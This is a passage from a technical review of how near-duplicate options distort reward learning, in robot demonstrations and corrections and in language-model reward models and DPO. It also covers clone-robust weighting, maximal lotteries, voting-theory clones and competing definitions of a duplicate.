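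Bobu and colleagues suggest that when the robot learns from 12 people at once, at least one demonstration is likely to fall in a sparse region. Under the Boltzmann model, that demonstration dominates whichever sample the robot uses, so the ten answers agree. If the demonstration happened to be unrepresentative, they would agree on the wrong reward. The researchers say they don't know whether LESS or the Boltzmann model is more accurate here, and that the Boltzmann model may be preferable when there are many varied demonstrations. This matters because companies that train robots usually want to learn from many people.

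### Pushing the robot instead of showing it

People also teach robots by correcting them. For example, a robot arm carries a cup along a path it has planned, and a person who thinks the cup is too high pushes the arm down. The robot then has to infer from the push what the person wants.

The first step is to decide what else the person could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, define the menu as all the ways the person could have displaced the arm at that moment. Each displacement stands for a complete trajectory, the one closest to the robot's plan that passes through the new position and keeps the same start and end. The menu therefore contains only smooth deformations of the robot's planned path, and excludes going round the other side of the table unless a push could bend the path that far.

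Crowding should usually be less of a problem within such a bundle. A small push changes the features roughly in proportion to its size, so evenly spaced pushes produce roughly evenly spaced features, and *D* is about the same for every option and cancels. The exception is a feature that stops changing. In the arm experiments on misspecified objectives, for example, the penalty for being near the laptop falls to zero beyond a certain radius, so every deformation outside that radius has the same value. If this were the only feature, a robot that added up all the possible pushes would count "far enough away" many times.

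In practice, the robot doesn't add them up. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues assume that a person trades off the quality of the new path against the effort of pushing, and then approximate *Z* by its value near the robot's current path. Only the difference between the two paths is left:

new θ = old θ − α(*f*(deformed path) − *f*(planned path)).

Here θ is the penalty the robot gives each feature, and α sets how fast it learns. Suppose the planned path carries the cup 30 centimetres above the table on average, the push lowers this to 20, and α is 0.01. The penalty on height then rises by 0.1. This update doesn't depend on how many similar ways the person could have pushed the arm, so LESS has nothing to correct. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still uses an update of this kind.

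The same work on misspecified objectives uses something close to the attribute rule when it estimates whether the robot's list of features can explain a correction. It assumes that a person first decides what features the path should have and then finds a push that achieves them. Pushes with the same result form a group, as trajectories with the same features do in LESS, but the person is more likely to choose a gentler push from the group than to choose at random. If someone pushes much harder than the change in features required, the robot infers that they probably care about something missing from its list, and learns less from the push.

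A person may need to push a robot several times to correct one movement. When two robot arms carry a bag of groceries, pushing one away from an obstacle can squeeze the bag until the person adjusts the other. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) scores the whole sequence of corrections by the reward of each intermediate path minus the effort. It then compares that score with the score of the best possible sequence, instead of with a sum over all possible sequences. Duplicates don't affect this comparison, because a second copy of the best sequence doesn't raise the maximum.

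Using the maximum protects the robot from duplicates, but it loses much of the information in how often people do things. In the table example, a robot that compared each trip only with the best available path would rate indifference as the most probable explanation if the person went left half the time, however many paths there were on the right. It would reach the same conclusion if the person went left three times out of four, because a preference of θ for left makes a left trip no more probable than indifference does, but makes each right trip less probable by a factor of exp(θ). Li and colleagues didn't examine this loss. Their experiments compared learning from the sequence with learning from each push separately or from the final path alone, and learning from the sequence worked best.

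Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, deliberately fill the menu with near-copies. Their robot generates slightly deformed versions of whatever the person did and trains a neural network to score the person's version higher. This needs no list of features and no sample of the whole space. In simulations and a user study, the robot learned tasks more accurately than with earlier methods, particularly tasks it had no features for. But because the comparisons are local, a demonstration on the left of the table can teach the robot how far from the edge to pass but not whether the person would have minded going right.

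### Since 2020

LESS won a best-paper award at the main conference on human-robot interaction in 2020, and the *Reward Models* lecture slides for Stanford's course on learning from human preferences cover it. But there seems to be no published study from 2021 to 2026 that repeats the browser experiment with more people, tests the feature-based measure of similarity on human choices, or uses LESS in a working robot. There is also little published criticism apart from Shah's analysis.

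Researchers have kept looking for better models of human behaviour, but mostly to fix other faults. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recommends estimating β from data, but warns against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann choice even with an estimated β. A better estimate of β does not solve the duplicates problem.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) models a person's habits by assigning probabilities to whole ways of behaving and updating them from the person's observed actions. The usual Boltzmann model treats each trip as an independent draw, so a robot that has seen someone pass an obstacle on the left is no surer which way they will go next time. In a simulated kitchen, the newer model predicted real people's actions far more accurately than the Boltzmann model. It would help a robot predict a person who always goes left, but it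 wasn't designed to stop near-copies of a trajectory from counting separately.

Two other proposals are closer to the duplicates problem. A few months before LESS, *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) pointed out that maximum-entropy learning gives any two trajectories constant odds, which it describes as a well-known issue in econometrics. It proposes a more general model that accounts for how the states a robot can pass through are connected.

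*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) models a demonstration as two Boltzmann choices. The person first picks a plan, such as going round the left of the table, and then a path that carries it out. This resembles nested logit with plans as nests, and it groups paths without a bandwidth or a distance between features. Whether it discounts near-copies depends on the β values of the two choices. Plans with lower "free energy" are more probable, and if the term has its usual meaning, a plan with more good paths has lower free energy. The ratio of the plan's β to the path's β then corresponds to λ in nested logit. If the two βs are equal, the three paths round the right of the table again get three quarters of the probability. If the plan's β is a fifth of the path's, they get 55%.

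## Do near-duplicate answers distort reward models for language models?

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so near-duplicates are even easier to produce in text than on a road network. They can distort a reward model whether people pick a favourite from a longer list or compare only two answers at a time. A longer list may contain several versions of one answer, as in the original bus example. When people compare pairs, the distortion comes from the whole collection of comparisons, if some answers appear in many versions and others in only one.

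### Several versions in one list

Suppose people choose from one answer of kind A and three nearly identical answers of kind B. A share *p* of them prefer B and divide evenly among the three versions. The Luce formula fits these choices with a weight of 1 − *p* for A and *p*/3 for each version of B, so the reward model ranks A above every version of B whenever *p* is below 3/4. If 70% of people prefer B, A's fitted reward is still higher by 0.25.

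In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a language model on people's choices.) They asked both models whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. They also used GPT-4 in place of the people choosing, and told it to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It picked one of GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, however many were on the list.

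They then trained a reward model on 800 such choices and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. When trained on pairs, the model nearly always scored GPT-4's answer higher. When trained on lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher and predicted the simulated choices less accurately than a coin toss. The experiment used one question and no human judges, so it illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't measure how large the problem is in real products.

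In general, a kind of answer gets the higher reward only if people choose it more often than they would by picking from the lists at random. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this for lists generated by the language model. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, and the language model gives that kind 80% of the time. With lists of four, the reward model ranks the popular kind first only if more than 66% of people prefer it. At 60%, it ranks the other kind first, and further training pushes the language model towards an answer that most people like less. As the lists get longer, the threshold approaches 80%. A language model that gives the popular answer most of the time is therefore more at risk of this reversal than one that gives it half the time.

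The same failure affects direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's probabilities to fit people's choices directly.

Xu and colleagues suggest turning each choice from a list into several pairwise choices. Counting the chosen answer as having beaten every other answer on the list leaves the threshold at 75%, because a vote for A counts as three wins over B, while a vote for B counts as only one win over A. Asking people to rank all four answers does work, because everyone who prefers B puts all three versions above A, so each pairing of A with a version of B splits 70 to 30 in B's favor.

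Developers who collect rankings of longer lists often convert them into pairs, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to language models. The problem with lists therefore mainly concerns systems that record a single pick. Xu and colleagues give the example of software that suggests several replies to a customer-service employee and learns from the one the employee sends. Best-of-three data can reveal correlations between options, but they would cause the same problem if an analyst fitted the Luce formula to them.

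Some training methods have a related problem even when answers are compared in pairs, because they treat the language model's probability of producing an answer as that answer's Luce weight. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the model can word in 10 ways, and 40% prefer an idea that it can word in 100 ways. To match people's choices, each wording of the first idea must be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. The total weights are then 15 and 100, so the model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers, because long answers can usually be worded in more ways than short ones.

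### What pairwise data teach when people disagree

A reward model trained on pairs can also change its mind about the best answer when somebody adds a duplicate. The reason is a property of the Bradley–Terry fit. Suppose each answer has its own score *r*, people have compared every pair equally often, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)). At the best-fitting scores, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference to the fit. For each answer *x*, this requires

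Σ σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)) = Σ P(*x* over *y*),

where both sums run over the other answers *y*. The average win rate that the model predicts for an answer therefore equals its actual average win rate. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the model ranks the answers in order of their average win rates.

The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, produces the same ranking. It gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them on each ballot. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with restating the result for reward models.

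The following example has three answers to one question and three groups of people.

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | B | C | A |
| 35% | A | B | C |
| 25% | A | C | B |

A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. Suppose somebody adds an exact copy of C to the data, and people choose between C and its copy at random.

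| Average win rate | A | B | C | Copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers | 60% | 57.5% | 32.5% | – |
| With a copy of C | 60% | 63.3% | 38.3% | 38.3% |

A leads at first, but B leads after a copy of C is added, even though nobody has changed their mind and 60% of people like A best. In the bus example, the copied option gains at its rivals' expense. Here, copying C mainly helps B, because comparisons with C now count twice and B wins them more often than A does.

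A's fitted score is 0.07 above B's without the copy and 0.11 below it with the copy. These gaps are small, but the next stage of training can magnify them. The standard method would ideally multiply each answer's original probability by exp(*tr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *t* controls how strongly training favours high scores. If *t* is 20 and the language model was equally likely to give A and B before this stage, it will then give A four times as often as B without the copy, and B about eight times as often as A with it.

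The order could not change if everyone's choices came from one shared set of Bradley–Terry scores. An answer with a higher score would do better against every opponent, including any copy, so it would have the higher average win rate whatever the mix of opponents. The figures in the example do not fit any such scores. A's odds are 1.5 to 1 against both B and C, so such scores would make B and C tie, but B beats C three to one.

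Disagreement is the simplest explanation for figures like these, but not the only one. If B and C came from related language models, people with the same tastes might judge between them more decisively than between either one and A, as voters in Chatbot Arena seem to do. That would also raise B's average win rate.

### Clones

In voting theory, a group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them, a definition Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. Voters may still prefer one clone to another. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone from a group never changes whether a candidate outside the group wins, or whether some member of the group wins. The Borda count is not independent of clones.

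Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the idea to reward models. They describe each answer by a list of numbers, and treat two answers as near-copies if their lists are close together. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of answers and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one has two effects:

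- the new answer and the one it resembles get scores within δ of each other;
- no existing answer's score changes by more than δ.

This is stricter than the voting condition because it covers every score, not just the winner. It applies only when the win rates in the data match those in the population. With too few comparisons, a near-copy adds evidence about what people think of the original, so the scores should change.

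They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, with the usual penalty on large scores, is not robust. Their counterexample has three groups of people, each of whom follows the Bradley–Terry formula with different rewards. Without a copy, the average win rates are 54% for answer *a*, 50% for *b* and 46% for *c*. Adding an exact copy of *c* puts *b* ahead of *a*, by 55% to 51%. Requiring copies to be closer would not prevent this failure, because it occurs even when the copy is exact.

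Engineers can deal with exact copies by merging their data before training, but near-copies are harder. If a program merges all answers within a fixed distance of each other, the scores can jump when an answer crosses that threshold, as the car's share jumps when an analyst treats two buses as one option.

### Weighting answers by how unusual they are

Procaccia and colleagues propose keeping the Bradley–Terry formula but giving less weight to comparisons that involve answers that are close to many others. They start with a space *S* of all possible answers. The weight *w*(*x*) of an answer in the data is the fraction of *S* that lies closer to *x* than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison between *x* and *y* then counts in proportion to *w*(*x*)*w*(*y*).

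They illustrate the weights with answers at three corners of a unit square. The answers at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding an answer at (0.9, 1), a near-copy of the last one, changes these weights to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.025, and the new answer gets 0.395. The two similar answers divide their weight very unevenly, but this matters little because they have similar win rates. Their combined weight rises only from 0.375 to 0.42, and it would rise less if they were closer together.

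The resulting method is robust to approximate clones if small changes in an answer cause only small changes in how much each person likes it. The proof shows that a near-copy takes its weight almost entirely from the answer it resembles and has almost the same win rates as that answer. Adding the near-copy therefore barely changes the function that training minimises or the scores that minimise it.

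LESS, the correction for robot trajectories, also gives less weight to options with close neighbours, but it does so by changing the predicted probability of each choice. Procaccia and colleagues' weighted maximum likelihood instead changes how much each pair counts, without changing the prediction for that pair. The resulting scores rank answers by their average win rate against a weighted mix of other answers.

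In the example with A, B and C, suppose each answer initially has a third of the space. An exact copy of C shares C's third, so A stays in the lead. But B would lead without any copies at all if C had more than 40% of the space. The correction makes the result independent of how many versions of C happen to be in the data, and dependent instead on how much of the space lies nearest to C. Halpern and colleagues make the same point in general terms: the guarantee holds only once somebody has decided how to describe answers and measure the distance between them. (Three of the survey's six authors developed the weighted method.)

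Stable scores can also be wrong. Suppose everybody in one population picks *b* over *a* two times in three. In another population, half the people nearly always pick *b*, and the other half pick *a* two times in three. Both populations choose *b* two thirds of the time overall, but *b*'s average advantage in reward can be far larger in the second. Procaccia and colleagues use a pair of populations like this to prove that no training method can always recover people's average rewards from pairwise choices, even with unlimited data.

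### Describing Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tried the weighted method on text by having the language model GPT-4o mini write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The model then simulated three types of visitor choosing between descriptions.

| Share of visitors | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
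| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

They made two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. In the first, the three topics appeared equally often. The second added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, so about half the descriptions were about food. They then trained small neural networks on each dataset and averaged the results over 20 runs.

The standard method gave romance the highest average score in the first dataset and art the highest in the second. With the weighted method, the scores hardly changed between the datasets, and romance scored highest in both. Romance also scored highest in both when the researchers used a different space *S*.

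The result matches the theory, but the researchers designed the study to produce it. The visitors' tastes have the same circular pattern as the counterexample in the proof, and the researchers chose which topic to duplicate. They point out that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not fall so neatly into categories, and that their study is not evidence of how common clones are in practice.

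The weights were also rough estimates. The researchers described each text by up to 1,500 numbers, drew 100,000 random points from a cube with that many dimensions, and counted how many fell nearest to each text. The average was about 50 points per text. They acknowledge that many points in the cube may not correspond to any reasonable answer. A text's weight could therefore depend largely on regions where no description of Paris would fall.

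### Letting the strength of preference vary

Disagreement causes the problem with pairs, so a natural response is to model differences between people during training. MixDPO, by Imai and colleagues, partly does this with a mixed logit. Where ordinary DPO uses one value of β for every comparison, MixDPO draws β from a log-normal or gamma distribution and estimates the distribution's shape during training.

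The researchers compared the two methods on three collections of human preferences. PRISM and Community Alignment deliberately include people with diverse values, while Anthropic HH concerns helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the percentage of each method's answers that another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred to those of a version without preference training.

| Data and language model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
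|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

Five of the twelve differences from DPO are statistically significant. Three are gains, all with Pythia on the two diverse collections. The other two are the gamma version's losses of 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH. The log-normal version never did worse than DPO and added only about 2% to the training time, so it looks like the safer choice.

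The researchers did not test duplicates, so these results provide little evidence about them. In MixDPO, people differ in how strongly they prefer the better answer but agree on which one is better. Like the Bradley–Terry model, it therefore cannot fit the example with A, B and C. If A beats B and C equally often, the model must give B and C the same score and predict that they tie, whatever the distribution of β. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out disagreement about what makes an answer good. A mixed logit in which people's tastes for features such as brevity or detail vary could represent such disagreement, but it would have to learn those tastes from data that often include only a few choices by each person.

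### Replacing the score with a lottery

Another approach gives up the single score. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities *p*(*x*), one for each answer, such that an answer drawn at random with these probabilities wins at least half the time against any fixed opponent *y*:

Σ *p*(*x*) P(*x* over *y*) ≥ 1/2,

where the sum runs over all the answers *x*, and a comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie. At least one such lottery always exists. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery gives it a probability of 1. In the example with A, B and C, that answer is A, with or without a copy of C.

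In the counterexample by Procaccia and colleagues, majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. The lottery gives *a* and *c* about 42.5% each and *b* 15%. Adding an exact copy of *c* splits its 42.5% between the two copies and changes nothing else.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a family of existing training methods has this lottery as its target. The best known is Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a language model whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a method from this family on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, by asking it to name its favourite colour. The training data were 2,048 simulated choices by a population in which two fifths rank the colours red, green, blue, and three fifths rank them blue, red,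 green.

Blue is the favourite of a majority, but red has the highest average win rate, 70% against 60% for blue. A language model trained with the standard method nearly always said red, while one trained with the lottery method nearly always said blue. When the researchers left green out of the data, both methods led to blue.

They present this as a test of irrelevant alternatives, but it is also a test of clones. Nobody ranks blue between red and green, so green is a clone of red by Tideman's definition, though everyone prefers red to green. Adding green helps red because red beats it every time. The reward model shows something like the attraction effect, even though green influenced none of the simulated people.

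Lotteries are less reliable when copies are not exact. Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original. Suppose A and B tie, so the lottery gives each a probability of 1/2, and somebody adds a near-copy of B that ties with B but beats A 50.1% of the time. A's probability must fall to zero, because any lottery that includes A would lose slightly to the new answer on average. The same would happen at 50.001%. In practice, Nash learning also penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point, which should soften these jumps.

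Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, use lotteries to compare whole language models and find another weakness, which is that small changes in the mix of voters can change the result sharply. On Arena votes pooled across languages, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though that model does noticeably worse in some languages than in others. Their "robust" lottery maximises the win rate in the group where it does worst, and spreads its probability over four models.

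The robust lottery also keeps the probabilities of all other models the same when a company adds near-copies of a model that are never better than the original against any opponent. An old release of a current model often fits this description. The theorem does not cover a new version that is slightly better, which is the kind companies usually want to add.

Unlike a reward model, a lottery also gives engineers no score for ranking two poor answers or filtering out bad ones, because it may assign both poor answers a probability of zero.

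### How often the problem is likely to arise

In pairwise data, duplicates change which answer ranks first only if three conditions hold. People must disagree in a way that no single set of scores can fit. Some kinds of answer must appear much more often than others. The leading answers must also win at different rates against the over-represented kind. In the example with A, B and C, B takes the lead once answers like C make up more than 40% of the data.

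Such a share is plausible. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's answers to one question tend to cluster around a few ideas, which it rewords, reorders or pads out. How often each idea appears therefore depends on the language model's habits and how engineers filter its output, as well as on what people want. People also often disagree about which answer is better, at least on questions of politics, taste or personal advice. On arithmetic questions, nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, so extra copies of the wrong answer will not rank it above the correct one.

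Giving common answers more weight can also be reasonable. If a company wants to know which answer would most improve on its language model's current answers, the average win rate against those answers is a sensible measure. This defence works only if the training data reflect how often the current model gives each answer. It is weaker if the copies come from an older model or from someone trying to manipulate the scores.

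Real reward models also differ from the ones in the theorems. People usually compare a given text only once, so a reward model must learn from similar texts, and a single network scores the answers to every question. Its rankings therefore need not follow average win rates exactly. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a restricted reward model can rank one answer above another that everybody prefers to it. Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. In the idealised setting, the fit then ranks answers by how many other answers they beat. That would keep A ahead of C's copies in the example, but if majority preferences form a cycle, copying one answer still puts the answer that beats it first.

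Experiments with simulated judges have shown that duplicates can reverse a reward model's ranking, using one question each about Oppenheimer, Paris and colours. They have not measured how often this happens in the data that companies use. The risk is probably small for a developer who trains on pairs and mostly on questions with agreed answers. It is greatest for contested questions on which the language model already tends to give one particular answer.

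## What counts as a duplicate?

Every correction for similarity depends on a judgement about which options are alike. Two buses that differ only in colour are an easy case. Harder cases include two equally good paths on opposite sides of a table, a chatbot's answer and a rewording of it, and a trip to Paris with and without a free cup of coffee. Researchers use at least four definitions of a duplicate, which classify some of these cases differently.

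| What duplicates must have in common | Red and blue bus | Paths on opposite sides | Reworded answer | Paris with and without coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Yes, but so does an equally good car | Yes | Yes, if equally well written | No |
| The features that affect the reward | Yes, unless colour matters | Yes | Yes, if only content matters | No, but nearly |
| Payoffs in every situation the chooser thinks possible | Yes, if they always run equally well | Yes, if neither side could be blocked | Yes, if neither could be clearer | No |
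| Effect on all other choices | Yes, if nobody responds to colour | Depends on the person | Depends on the reader | No, though Rome's share hardly changes |

### Equal value and equal features

Equal value is too broad a definition of a duplicate. The traveller likes the car as much as either bus, so a rule that merged equally good options would merge all three. It would also merge Paris with Rome, but separate the two trips to Paris because one includes coffee.

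If duplicates must have equal features, and not just equal value, the car does not count as a duplicate of the buses. But LESS, which compares robot trajectories by their features, can treat all four paths round the table (one on the left and three on the right) as duplicates if its only features are length and distance from the table. It then predicts that the person will go left a quarter of the time, although someone who first picks a side will go left half the time.

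Adding the side to the list of features would fix the prediction, but this person doesn't care which side they pass on, so the side doesn't affect the reward. A model may therefore need two lists, one of the features that make an option good and one of the features people use to group the options. The lists overlap, but they need not be the same.

### Equal payoffs in every situation

People often don't know how good their options are, and finding out takes effort. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, model someone who starts with beliefs about what each option might be worth and decides what to investigate before choosing. Information has a cost, which is proportional to how much it reduces the person's uncertainty. The best strategy leads to the choice probabilities

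P(*a*) = *p*(*a*) exp(*v*(*a*)/*c*) / Σ *p*(*b*) exp(*v*(*b*)/*c*),

where *v*(*a*) is the true payoff of option *a*, *c* is the cost of a unit of information, and *p*(*a*) is how often the person would choose *a* on average over all the situations they think possible. If nothing distinguishes the options beforehand, every *p*(*a*) is the same and the Luce formula results. Someone who knows that two buses are the same and the car is different does have information that distinguishes them, so the Luce formula need not apply.

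In this theory, two options are duplicates if the person is certain that their payoffs are equal, even without knowing what the payoffs are. A traveller may not know whether the buses are fast today but still know that they are equally fast. Matějka and McKay prove that adding a duplicate leaves the probability of choosing each of the other options unchanged.

The theory determines only the combined probability of the duplicates, not how people divide between them. That is reasonable for look-alike products on a web page, where position can decide which one gets the click. It is less helpful for the paths round the table, because if the person is certain that all four are equally good, they are all duplicates, and the theory is compatible with any share going left.

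It handles the free coffee well. The plain trip to Paris is worse than the trip with coffee in every situation, so the traveller never chooses it. That leaves Rome and Paris with coffee, and the choice between them will be close to even as long as the traveller still finds the cities worth comparing. This result doesn't require anyone to decide how similar the two trips to Paris are.

The theory also gives a new reason why adding an option can make an existing one more popular, which no random utility model allows. Suppose a person can take a safe option or a risky one that is usually worse. Checking which is better today isn't worthwhile, so they always take the safe one. Adding a third option with large possible gains and losses makes checking worthwhile. The person then sometimes learns that the original risky option is the best of the three and takes it.

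### Duplicates belong to the chooser

Gul and colleagues call two options duplicates if swapping one for the other, on any menu, leaves the probability of choosing each remaining option unchanged. They describe duplicates as "a property of the choice rule and not of the objects", and argue that physical resemblance can't settle whether two options are duplicates because that depends on whether the chooser responds to the difference. Two buses that are duplicates for most commuters are different options for a football supporter who refuses to ride in a rival team's colours.

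This definition gives a sensible answer for the paths round the table. Suppose someone goes left half the time whenever the menu has paths in both directions. With one left path and two right paths, each right path has a probability of 1/4. If a third right path replaces the left one, the probability of each original right path rises to 1/3. The left path is therefore not a duplicate of the new one for this person, even though they like both equally.

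However, the test works only if the options are varied enough. If the only options are a car, a red bus and a blue bus, all equally attractive, every pair passes. When people choose between the car and the blue bus, each has a share of 1/2. Replacing the car with the red bus leaves the blue bus at 1/2, and replacing the blue bus with the red bus leaves the car at 1/2. Adding an equally attractive bicycle lets the test tell the car from a duplicate bus. People offered the car, the blue bus and the bicycle take the bicycle a third of the time. That share stays the same if the red bus replaces the blue bus, but rises to a half if the red bus replaces the car.

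Whether two options are nearly duplicates depends on what else is on the menu. Replacing the plain trip to Paris with the one that includes free coffee hardly affects Rome's share. But if the other option is a second agency's trip to Paris with coffee, the same replacement cuts that agency's share from 100% to 50%.

A learner that adopts the behavioural definition has to identify which options a person treats as the same before it can infer what the person values, but it can identify them only from the person's choices. Someone who goes left round the table half the time may be indifferent between the two sides, or may see four separate paths and prefer the only one on the left. Observing more trips past the same table can't distinguish these explanations.

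Changing the menu, for example by closing two of the right-hand paths, can break the circle, but a home robot usually can't rearrange the furniture to run such a test. A planner forecasting demand for a new bus has no data on choices that include it. In both cases, the analyst has to use a description of the options to predict which ones people will treat as the same.

### Similarity is a matter of degree

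Few real options are exact duplicates, and near-duplication is not transitive. Option *a* can be nearly the same as *b*, and *b* nearly the same as *c*, when *a* and *c* are clearly different. For example, a bus company could repaint a bus from red to blue in a hundred steps so small that nobody could tell each shade from the next. If an analyst merged every indistinguishable pair, red and blue would count as the same option, even for passengers who care about the colour. Drawing a line somewhere between them would avoid this, but it would separate two shades that look the same.

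A gradual measure of similarity avoids drawing a line between duplicates and other options, but it needs a scale. The bandwidth sets this scale in LESS, as do λ in nested logit and the correlations in correlated probit. Measured similarity also depends on the units of the features. Suppose path A is 5 metres long and passes 0.3 metres from a table. Path B is the same length but passes 0.6 metres from the table, and path C passes as close as A but is 5.4 metres long. With both features in metres, B is closer to A than C is, at a distance of 0.3 compared with 0.4. If the distance from the table is in centimetres instead, B is 30 units from A and C is still 0.4 away, so C is closer.

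In the Luce model the change of units would be harmless, because the fitted weight on each centimetre would be a hundredth of the weight on each metre. A similarity measure does not adjust automatically. Dividing each feature by its spread in the data removes the units, but the result then depends on which paths are in the data. One path that passes 3 metres from the table would make all the others look more alike in their distance from it. It might be better to weight each feature by how much the person cares about it, but that is what the robot is trying to learn.

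### Near-clones in elections

Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, and some voting rules guarantee that removing one clone makes no real difference to the result. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) studies what happens to this guarantee when a few voters rank another candidate between the two. The ballots below show that the guarantee can fail and that near-cloning isn't transitive.

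| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A | B | C |
| 50 | C | B | A |
| 1 | A | C | B |

B and C are exact clones. A and B are near-clones, because only one of the 101 voters separates them. But A and C are at opposite ends of the other 100 ballots.

If near-clones are interchangeable, then when a winner withdraws, its near-clone should win. No candidate here can meet this requirement. If A wins and withdraws, B should win, but C beats B by 51 votes to 50. If B wins and withdraws, C should win, but A beats C by 51 to 50. If C wins and withdraws, B should win, but A beats B by 51 to 50. The argument applies to every rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates. It also works with any larger odd number of voters, so the requirement fails however close the candidates are to being exact clones.

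Delemazure also considers a weaker requirement, that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing the result. With four or more candidates, three rules that are safe against exact clones (instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule) can fail even this. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. In one of his examples, with 101 voters, 97 rank candidates *a* and *b* next to each other. If all four candidates stand, *a* wins, but if either *a* or *b* withdraws, *d* beats the remaining one of the pair by 51 votes to 50. With only three candidates and a single winner, instant runoff meets the weaker requirement if no more than a third of voters separate the pair, and the other two rules always meet it.

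These failures are less common in real votes. Delemazure examined 1,070 local elections in Scotland, 48 figure-skating competitions and 2,581 small discussion groups. In each group, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise the group's opinions. The table shows how often removing one option from a pair left the result essentially unchanged. A pair counts as near-clones here if at least one voter, but no more than 20% of voters, ranked another option between the two.

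| Voting rule | Exact clones, AI-written statements | Near-clones, AI-written statements | Near-clones, Scottish elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 100% | 85% | 94% |
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% | 94% |
| Borda count | 91% | 71% | 84% |
| Most first choices wins | 91% | 73% | 84% |

The rules that are safe against exact clones also do better with near-clones, though their safety is no longer guaranteed. The Scottish elections contained no exact clones, even among candidates of the same party. In the skating competitions, all four rules were safe against every near-clone, mainly because most competitions had a clear winner.

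Voters can rank two candidates next to each other without finding them alike. Nearly half of the skating competitions had exact clones, because the judges largely agreed on the order and so put skaters of similar ability next to each other. When everybody ranks options on the same scale, clones can be merely close in value, and that definition of a duplicate was too broad for the bus example. This also makes it harder to interpret the results for the AI-written statements, which are the closest of the three datasets to reworded answers. About 37% of the groups had exact clones, compared with the 17% expected if people had ranked the statements at random. Similar wording and agreement about which statements were best may each explain part of the difference.

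### Asking people what is similar

Another way to find duplicates is to ask people which options are alike, separately from asking what they prefer. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show people three movements of a robot arm and ask which two are most similar. A neural network then learns to represent each movement as a point, placing the chosen pair close together and the third movement further away. Two movements should end up close if they are alike in the ways that matter, such as both keeping a mug away from a laptop, even if the arm moves quite differently.

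In simulations with a complex robot arm, the network learned almost nothing useful from 100 such questions. With 1,000, it learned preferences better than networks trained without similarity questions. Ten people then answered 100 questions each. The network trained on their answers was about twice as good as a random network at capturing two features, the mug's distance from the table and from the laptop. It also helped the robot learn the preferences of a person whose similarity answers it had not been trained on.

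This is encouraging, but the researchers had told participants about both features beforehand, and most participants had a technical background. Some found it hard to answer when both features changed at once, because they had to decide which difference was larger. So the problem of scale remains even when people judge similarity themselves. Bobu and colleagues used the network to learn rewards and did not test whether it would stop near-duplicate trajectories from distorting those rewards.

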